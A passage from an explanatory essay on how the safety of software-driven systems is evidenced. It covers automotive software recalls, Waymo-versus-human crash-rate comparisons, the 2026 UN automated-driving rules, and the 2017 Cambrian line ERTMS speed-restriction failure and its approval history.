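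Private counts that try to isolate software faults disagree. For 2025, AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* reports 232 software recalls covering nearly 18 million vehicles, while the firm Recall Masters counted 119 covering 8.19 million, according to Digital Dealer. A software update can also compensate for a hardware fault (Warren 2024, *Software-Related Recalls and Auto Industry's Ongoing Evolution*), so counting software fixes does not give the number of software faults.

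Even an agreed count would be hard to interpret. Modern cars have far more software than those of 2011, so total faults could rise even if there were fewer per thousand lines of code. A remote update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, and because such updates cost carmakers little, firms may issue them for smaller problems. On average, owners had completed the repair for only 73% of vehicles in 2024 recalls. Remote updates don't require a trip to the dealer, so they may leave fewer unrepaired cars on the road, and drivers could be safer even as the recall count rises.

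Researchers cannot compare products that conform to ISO 26262 with others, mainly because carmakers do not publish which components they built to the standard, at what ASIL, or what the reviewers found. No published study appears to have measured the standard's effect on recalls or crashes, and *Automotive System Safety* notes that the standard contains no claim that compliance will prevent recalls. A useful study would need these unpublished records from several manufacturers, as well as fault rates per mile or hour of driving for similar components. It would also have to account for the possibility that the most careful firms adopted the standard first.

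Cars at least accumulate many hours of driving. NASA assumed in its timing analysis that the relevant Camrys drove about a billion hours a year. By the rule of three, a year without a dangerous failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about three per billion hours. That is below ISO 26262's target of fewer than ten random hardware failures per billion hours at ASIL D. The standard has no such target for software.

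*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) argues that the quality of operating records limits the reliability claims they can support. The Camry's event recorder did not record when the engine computer restarted, and a restart took about a tenth of a second, too short for a driver to notice. A year with no confirmed software failures may therefore still have had failures that nobody could confirm.

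## Driverless cars and the use of crash rates as evidence

Nobody could say how often the Camry's software failed, partly because the car kept no record of it. Driverless cars are much better documented. Since 2021, companies that run them in the United States have had to report their crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Researchers can therefore calculate Waymo's crash rate per mile and compare it with that of human drivers. These comparisons are the best-developed outcome evidence for any AI system.

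Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now operates in more than ten US cities. Its software does all the driving within a set area, although staff can advise it remotely in confusing situations.

### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires a company to report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency wrote the order mainly to find defects. Until June 2025 it covered any physical contact, so one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers rarely report such minor contact, and more than half of all US crashes are never reported to police. Comparing company reports directly with police records would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

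Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to make the records comparable. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of which described the same crash. For example, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both had to report every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then read the companies' written accounts and excluded 239 incidents that occurred off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They excluded two more because the accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

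For each crash, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They ignored repair costs because a light knock can break an expensive sensor. That damage can also disable the car, so the need for a tow is a poor measure of a crash's severity. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did, even though the driverless car was usually the one that was hit.

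Teoh and colleagues always classified a crash as reportable if an airbag went off, but usually did not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged 80 crashes reportable, 79 possibly reportable and 577 not reportable. They then counted all the possibly reportable crashes as reportable, which makes the driverless cars look less safe.

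The test is subjective, but the federal records allow a check because they note police involvement. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes that the researchers judged reportable, 42% of those judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues infer that their count is, if anything, too high. The percentages don't support this. Sixteen percent of the remaining 577 crashes is about 92, and adding the police cases from the other two groups gives about 180, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Raising Waymo's crash rate in proportion would still leave it 64% below the human rate, so the error would not change the main finding.

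Jang repeated the exercise by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a written version of the test. On the same kind of sample, the model classified 27% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%. Its classifications changed in about 18% of cases when Jang added or removed details that should not have mattered. Both methods depend on accounts written by the companies. In 46% of the crashes where the federal form named a police agency, Jang found that the written account never mentioned the police and the model classified the crash as not reportable.

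Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas and years was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, at 0.28 per million miles compared with 1.49.

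### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

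Austin is the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but the result depends on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate there could have been far below or far above the human rate. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher.

The human figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If city streets are more dangerous than those around them, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. The Phoenix comparison may overstate it, because Arizona drivers must report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so Arizona police probably record more minor crashes by human drivers.

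Pooling the cities has little effect on the comparison. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate for each city, they would have had about 192 crashes over the same miles. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, its cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that figure includes no difference.

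### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers and updates it as new federal data appear. The September 2026 version covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. In announcing these figures, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the crashes Waymo had and the crashes expected from its human benchmark, so it depends on the benchmark.

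| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to December 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Injury crashes counted | Those a reasonable person would report to police | All with any reported injury |
| Human comparison | Whole urban areas | Waymo's counties, weighted towards the districts where it drives most |
| Correction for unreported human crashes | None | Assumes 32% of injury crashes go unreported |
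| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The two reductions almost match because the Waymo rate and the human rate are both about two and a half times as high in Waymo's version. Waymo's own rate is higher because it counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would have reported. Its human rate is higher partly because it is corrected for unreported crashes. The correction assumes that police never learn of 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit each city.

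The choice of streets matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's rate is 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes explains less than a third of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards the busy districts where its cars drive. That weighting is reasonable, since a taxi fleet should be compared with other cars on the same streets. Comparing Waymo's count of its own injury crashes with the IIHS human rate would give a reduction of 47% in San Francisco instead of 90%. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo's cars, but it shows how much the estimated reduction depends on the benchmark.

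Both studies count injuries to anyone in the crash, and a driverless car may have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Across all driverless operators, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the injury share rose to 44% and the gap fell to about 22 points, so empty cars explained about 42% of the original gap. Empty cars affect how often a crash hurts someone but not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries.

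Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

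These methods have different weaknesses and all find a large reduction in crashes, which is good reason to believe that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver on the same kinds of street. The methods are not fully independent, since every rate uses Waymo's mileage figures, and two of the IIHS researchers wrote a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

### What the record can show about deaths

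Deaths are rare enough that even 271 million miles may not settle the matter. Americans had 1.02 road deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. By the rule of three, the upper limit for a fleet falls to that rate only after it has driven

*n* = 3 ÷ (1.02 / 100,000,000) ≈ 294 million miles

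without a death. Kalra and Paddock first set out this problem for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND Corporation published in 2016. Using the death rate of the time, they arrived at 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

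Waymo has since driven almost that far carrying paying passengers. When it was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average driver. But Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would cover 294 million miles in less than 18 months.

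In September 2025, however, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned into a parking lot. The rider fell in front of another car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). With one death in 271 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles. Waymo would need to reach about 460 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring that limit down to 1.02.

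That comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo because the two rates count different things. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national figure records one death against the miles of both cars. For Waymo, any fatal crash counts in full against its miles, even if the other driver caused it. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human-driven vehicles in the four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six. With one fatal crash, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is below the human rate, but a second would raise the limit to 2.3, slightly above it.

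The conclusion therefore depends on one or two crashes. The IIHS researchers found no deaths in the federal reports up to December 2024, and Understanding AI's review covers mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, so there may have been other deaths outside those periods. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. It includes them in its category of serious injury or worse, where its cars had about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. This is strong evidence about severe harm in general, but it supports a claim about deaths only if driverless cars reduce deaths about as much as serious injuries, which is plausible but unproven.

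### Why the measure is fragile

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats studies that divide crashes by miles as stronger evidence than plain incident counts, but notes that problems remain. The most basic is that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. The IIHS researchers judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, they could not tell whether it crashed more often or had fewer minor crashes to report. Tesla redacts the accounts of its crashes, according to Understanding AI. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates probably describe one of the better operators.

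Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56% as large. This method can include every operator, though Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample. It cannot show whether any operator's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

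Companies also write the crash reports themselves. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not reported the crash fully.

Since 16 June 2025, the reporting order has set minimum amounts of property damage closer to those in police reporting rules. This removes hundreds of trivial reports from the data, but total crash counts before and after that date are not comparable, and a fall in reports in 2025 could reflect the new threshold instead of better driving. According to Waymo, injury and airbag crashes are less affected because companies must still report them.

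Both comparisons exclude freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the IIHS study period, so the study left out the 22% of human crashes that happened there. Waymo's own comparison still covers only surface streets. In October 2025, before Waymo had opened freeways to its whole fleet, a routing error sent one of its cars that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right lane. A little over two minutes later, an SUV tried to go round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

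This crash would not have counted against Waymo even on a city street, because its comparison includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police databases treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is consistent, but it leaves out the harm a car can do by stopping in the wrong place, which Understanding AI identified as the most common mistake in Waymo's recent crash reports.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) argues that after a software change or a move to a new city, it is uncertain how relevant earlier driving remains, and it looks for conservative ways to give the old miles partial credit. Waymo pools the miles from every release, noting that most are recent and that splitting them would weaken the statistics. Suppose the 271 million miles were spread evenly over three software versions in five cities. Each of the 15 groups would have 18 million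 miles and, at Waymo's average rate, about 12 injury crashes. Human drivers would have about 68 by Waymo's benchmark, so each group would be large enough to detect a large difference in injury crashes. It would be very weak evidence about deaths, because a version with twice the human rate of fatal crashes would still have about a 45% chance of having none in 18 million miles.

### School buses and school zones

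A low average crash rate can also hide a specific and dangerous fault. In late 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, where children may be crossing, 19 times that school year. Waymo recalled its software that December to correct the behaviour. It reported no injuries from these events, so none of them appears in its crash rates. Waymo's figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and no serious injuries.

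Calculating how often Waymo's cars illegally pass stopped school buses would require a different measure of exposure, the number of stopped buses they encountered. A comparison with human drivers, who also pass them illegally, would require the same figure for those drivers. Nobody publishes either figure. The district noticed the problem because it was monitoring its own buses, and it could see without a statistical comparison that the cars were breaking the law in the same way each time. Since the cars share their software, an error by one suggests that the others could make it too.

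In January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, faster than a person could have. The speed limit at that spot was 25, but a school zone with a limit of 15 began 40 feet away. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. In Waymo's figures, the collision counts as one injury crash among about 180. A crash investigator can examine whether a careful driver would have slowed down near a school at that hour, which the crash rate does not show.

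Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Santa Monica crash was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit a person or vehicle and could plausibly share the blame. The review relied mainly on Waymo's own reports, but its finding is consistent with the IIHS study, in which Waymo's cars had a low rate of running into others.

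Even a reliable comparison with human drivers does not establish that a car is safe enough, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says that it uses crash data as a check after deployment, and that it decides whether to release each new version through its own safety reviews and a safety case. Regulators have recently adopted a similar division between reviews before release and crash data after deployment.

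### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. One version is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the other is a global technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars, such as the United States. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States support the rules.

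A manufacturer must first set up a safety management system that covers the automated driving system from design to use on the road, and auditors check it. The manufacturer then tests the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and must show that its simulations are credible. It assembles the results into a safety case, which must show that the system can perform the entire driving task without unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, by contrast, covers only malfunctions. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its performance, and each car must record safety data.

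The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The explanation appears in a session record in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum.

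The evidence from American roads helps explain that choice. A brake test can specify a pedal force and a stopping distance, but no list of tests could cover every situation a driverless car will meet, and developers could tune their software to pass the listed tests. Crash rates cover real situations but are available only after millions of miles. Before that, a regulator has to rely on the manufacturer's argument that the car is safe and some assurance that the manufacturer is competent. Monitoring then tests that argument against what happens on the road. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot had a similar plan for medical software but could not compel companies to supply the data, whereas the UN rules require monitoring and reporting.

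The FIA, which represents motoring clubs and governs motor sport, supported the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director said the true test would come from operational experience and regulators should revise the rules as evidence accumulates. The FIA also wanted clearer limits on what a manufacturer may expect of a person who has to take over driving. China's delegate said that more work was needed and that China's national version adds more detailed provisions, according to session records in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

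Much will depend on who examines the safety case. At a drafting session, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom's delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could therefore admit cars based on a review it had no part in. If manufacturers can choose where to apply, they may favour a lenient authority, much as Gujarat's factories could choose lenient auditors.

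The required level of safety is also hard to measure. UN News reported that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in the IIHS and Waymo comparisons, but there is no crash rate for competent drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober, rested and attentive. Waymo has tested its software in simulation against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but says it cannot turn this model into a crash rate for the same reason. A car would clearly fail if monitoring showed that it did worse than the average driver. A car that did better than average might still fall short of the UN standard, and reviewers would again have to decide using the safety case.

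## Railway signalling and the Cambrian line failure of 2017

The UN rules for driverless cars ask a manufacturer to argue that its system is safe and ask an authority to check the argument. Railways have worked in a similar way for decades. *Independent Safety Assessment Of A Computer Based Signalling System* (Catmur and Fabbian, 1996) described how Hong Kong's metro company hired an independent safety assessor to audit the development of its new train control system and report to the company for action. European standards have since made such assessors a normal part of approval. Signalling engineers also work to very strict numerical safety targets, so their experience shows how far documents can support a numerical safety claim.

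### How signalling software gets approved

Signalling keeps trains apart, locks the points while a train crosses them and, on newer lines, enforces speed limits. Engineers first list how each function could fail dangerously, such as a signal showing green when another train occupies the track ahead. For each hazard they set a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour, which determines the SIL. In EN 50129, each SIL covers a tenfold range of these rates. The last column below applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

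| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per billion hours | Failure-free running needed by one system |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10 to 100 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 to 10 | 34,000 years |

Three European standards govern railway signalling. EN 50126 covers safety management over a system's whole life, including the hazard log, where developers record each danger and how they control it. EN 50128, now replaced by EN 50716, covers how they write the software. EN 50129 covers the safety case and the approval of signalling electronics.

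Engineers usually draw the software development process as a V. Down the left side, they turn the railway's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then a design and finally code, checking each stage against the one before. Up the right side, they test the smallest units, then the assembled software, then the complete system against the original requirements. The railway buying the system has to help write the system requirements because it knows how its staff will use the equipment.

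EN 50129 describes three kinds of safety case. A *generic product* safety case is an argument that a reusable component meets its target on any railway that uses it as specified. A *generic application* safety case covers a set of components for one type of use, such as a control centre. A *specific application* safety case covers a single installation, such as one line. Each builds on the one before, so the case for an installation is weaker if nobody has made the case for its components. The independent safety assessor reviews these documents, and the railway's own experts then decide whether to accept them.

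### Why nobody can prove SIL 4 by use

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) sets out the European targets in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). For the trackside equipment of the European Train Control System, the tolerable rate was one dangerous random failure per billion hours, which corresponds to SIL 4. To support that rate from use alone, a railway would need

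*n* = 3 ÷ (1 / 1,000,000,000) = 3 billion hours

without a dangerous failure. One installation running day and night would take about 340,000 years. A thousand identical installations would take 340 years, and nobody could change the software in the meantime.

Two papers from 1993 set out this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed that backup programs do not avoid it. If their failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring the rate of such rare joint failures would take about as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

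Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must already have seen a billion or have other strong evidence about the system.

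The European figure applies only to random failures, such as a component burning out, which engineers can estimate from the known failure rates of parts. Software mistakes have no such rates, so the standards prescribe development methods for each SIL instead. According to RAIB, following the EN 50128 method gives the necessary confidence in the finished software. Software therefore qualifies as SIL 4 if its developers used the SIL 4 methods, without anyone having measured its failure rate. Fenton and Neil criticised IEC 1508 for the same unstated prediction, that using the prescribed methods will make software reliable enough.

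### The restart on the Cambrian line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury, near the Welsh border, to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli on the coast. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main-line tracks, chose them as the country's pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System. The system went into full use on the lines in March 2011 and removed the need for signals beside the track. A computer in Machynlleth, the radio block centre, radios each train how far it may go and how fast. A screen in the cab shows the driver the limit, and the train's equipment supervises its speed.

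In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions applied on the coastal branch. All protected level crossings where people needed more time to see an approaching train. Signallers entered the restrictions through a separate system called GEST, which sent them to the radio block centre and kept a copy.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth sent a request for a stretch of track that it had already released and that the radio block centre had since assigned to another train. The programmers had not foreseen this conflict, but they had written the software to restart whenever it could not resolve one. The restart wiped the temporary speed restrictions from the radio block centre's memory. The GEST system should have sent them again but did not.

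GEST's screen still showed the restrictions with green flags, indicating that they were in force. The signallers were instructed to compare the screen with a printed list and then click a button to let trains run. The screen matched the list, and GEST's internal check, which should have blocked the button, had also failed. Normal working resumed at about 23:19.

The next morning three trains ran along the coast without the restrictions, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the cab display, and staff discovered that the restrictions were missing. Nobody was hurt.

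Staff then ran the trains by spoken and written instructions while a technician tried to reload the data. On the advice of an engineer from the supplier, Ansaldo STS, the technician deleted GEST's database and staff typed the restrictions in again. Normal service returned at 15:50, but the deletion and the restarts had destroyed much of the evidence. Few records of the original design work survived either. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo STS, had to build a replica in France and work out from the software itself how GEST operated.

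The tests on the replica pointed to one part of the GEST program, the *Operation thread*. It sent restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the signallers' screen with the restrictions the centre held. The thread had stopped, most probably after reading a corrupted database entry. The screen changed only when the thread reported a change, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart. Two neighbouring parts of the program checked their external connections every half second, but nothing checked the Operation thread. An error message probably appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where no staff normally worked.

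Ansaldo had designed the radio block centre to SIL 4 but GEST only to SIL 2, and Ansaldo relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. If, for example, GEST failed to send the restrictions once in a million hours, signallers missed one such failure in a thousand, and the two errors were independent, trains would run without the restrictions once in a billion hours. But the failure that stopped the upload also froze the signallers' screen, so even a perfectly careful signaller would have released the trains. Butler and Finelli had warned about relying on independence that nobody has demonstrated.

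### How the fault passed approval

Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the requirements for GEST, and colleagues in Spain wrote the software. Under the requirements, the screen had to constantly show which restrictions were in force. The requirements did not include the need for this information to reach the screen by a different route from the upload, although the safety argument depended on that separate route. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably never knew it was needed.

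The hazard log recorded the danger and included a safety requirement that the data on the screen always match the data in the radio block centre. The validation report assigned this requirement to test 27, but that test could not have shown whether GEST met it. Ansaldo had no written analysis of what would happen if a single thread stopped. EN 50129 requires designers to look for single faults that can defeat a safety function, and RAIB could not establish why the designers had missed this one.

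GEST also had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo had developed GEST from software for a Spanish high-speed line and was adapting it at the same time for a French line between Paris and Strasbourg. For the Cambrian lines, Ansaldo argued that the French version was safe and then analysed the differences between the two projects. In its safety report, which Network Rail countersigned, Ansaldo stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the French design was still unfinished.

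The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed part of the problem. It objected, in its most serious category of comment, that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case, and instead sent SNCF's comments on a safety document covering the whole French signalling system. Five of the comments concerned GEST, and Ansaldo had resolved all five. The assessor accepted this as evidence that someone independent had examined GEST, and closed its objection.

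Ansaldo later changed the French design. Maintenance staff in a separate building managed the restrictions on that line, so signallers would have had to ask them to check the screen after every restart. To avoid this, Ansaldo made the French radio block centre store the restrictions in memory that survives a restart, which also happened to remove the weakness. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers there checked the screen.

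Network Rail's expert panel accepted the safety case without finding these gaps. The company had little experience with the new technology, so it had hired specialists and set up review groups. However, it had not asked them or the assessor to examine GEST's requirements critically. The body that certified the system against European rules did not have to study GEST in detail, because those rules did not cover it.

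The organisations did not follow the standards, which is a reasonable defence of the standards themselves, but the checks on compliance also failed. The assessor noticed that the generic product safety case was missing but then closed its objection, and Network Rail's review did not notice the departure from the standard. RAIB thought that a rigorous safety case would probably have exposed the fault. Hitachi disputes that anyone could have written one, because GEST runs on ordinary commercial hardware and software.

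The documents were also close to the direct evidence that the National Research Council committee wanted. They contained the right claim, that the screen matches the radio block centre, but a reviewer who asked for the evidence behind it would have found an empty test. The assessor instead asked whether somebody had assessed the product, and a document from SNCF was enough to answer that.

### What six years of service had shown

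The system had run for about six and a half years, or 58,000 hours, before the failure. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 52,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, which is too high to show that the system met even SIL 1.

Hours of service are a poor measure of exposure to this fault, because it could affect trains only after a restart. The radio block centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year by 2017, and more often in earlier years, so it had probably restarted at least 70 times. Even 70 successful restarts would be compatible with a failure rate as high as one in 23. RAIB found that the previous restart, on 27 September, had reloaded the speed restrictions correctly, so the database must have become corrupted in the following three weeks. The design fault had been present from the start, but the events that exposed it had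 not previously occurred together in service.

A single failure is more informative than a clean record of the same length. With one failure in 58,000 hours, the lower end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 440 per billion hours, 44 times the most lenient SIL 4 limit. The gap is large, even though the estimate is somewhat unfair. The line attracts attention only because it failed, and including similar systems without a failure would lower the figure.

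The restarts were an earlier warning. Software failures in the radio block centre disrupted trains more than three times as often as the reliability target allowed. Most of these failures were safe in themselves, since the computer stopped giving trains permission to move. But each restart made safety depend on GEST and the signallers, and RAIB criticised this reliance. A regulator that tracked restarts as well as accidents could have questioned the system years before a train passed a crossing too fast.

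### The recommendations and the repair

RAIB made five recommendations. Its *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) lists three as closed by June 2023. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the British rail regulator, closed the other two in March 2024.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set a mandatory safety procedure for buying and changing critical software | Network Rail | Closed by June 2023 |
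| Review how the company designs and validates such software | Hitachi | Closed by June 2023 |
| Collect and share lessons from software failures | Network Rail | Closed in March 2024, with a public library of case studies |
| Save the data needed for an investigation before restoring service | Network Rail, with Hitachi | Closed by June 2023 |
| Make the correct restrictions available after a restart, to SIL 4 | Hitachi | In use since May 2022, closed in March 2024 |

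ORR closes a recommendation when the organisation has considered it and either shown what it did or justified doing nothing. Closure therefore reflects a judgement about the response and does not measure whether signalling has become safer. The case studies come mainly from outside the rail industry.

Network Rail changed its procedures shortly after the incident. Signallers had to enter all restrictions by hand after a restart, and staff had to confirm them with a test train before normal service resumed. Staff later used a separate data logger to check the upload and verified every day that trains were receiving the restrictions. These checks do not rely on the GEST screen, so they provide some of the independence that the original design lacked.

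Hitachi's permanent repair took until 2022. It reused the French version of GEST and stored the restrictions in memory that survives a restart. Stewart (2024), in *RAIB Report*, explained why ORR accepted it. Tests had shown that the 2017 failure could no longer happen, but the argument that the software met SIL 4 did not rely significantly on testing. It rested on compliance with EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, which an assessor and then an expert panel had reviewed. Network Rail thus had direct evidence about the fault it knew of and process evidence about any others. It had little choice, because SIL 4 requires a failure rate too low to demonstrate practically by testing, although the original approval had also relied on a claim of compliance.

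Some designs depend less on such arguments. The operator of HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, told ORR that the line's signalling keeps speed restrictions in the computers that control the track. A computer that restarts automatically applies all the protections in its area. A loss of data therefore slows or stops trains, whereas on the Cambrian lines a missing restriction looked the same as permission to run at full speed. A reviewer can check for this behaviour without estimating how often the software fails.

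Simon French, then the chief inspector of rail accidents, drew a similar lesson in a statement that RAIB published with the report: "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed". He also warned about systems built from "black boxes", bought off the shelf or taken from another application, whose failure modes nobody fully understands.

### The Hong Kong test collision

At 2:44 am on 18 March 2019, two empty metro trains collided at a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong. The MTR Corporation, which runs the metro, was testing new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line outside service hours. The trains were travelling at 19 km/h and 31 km/h. One driver pressed the emergency stop button, but too late to prevent the collision. Both drivers went to hospital for checks and left the same day.

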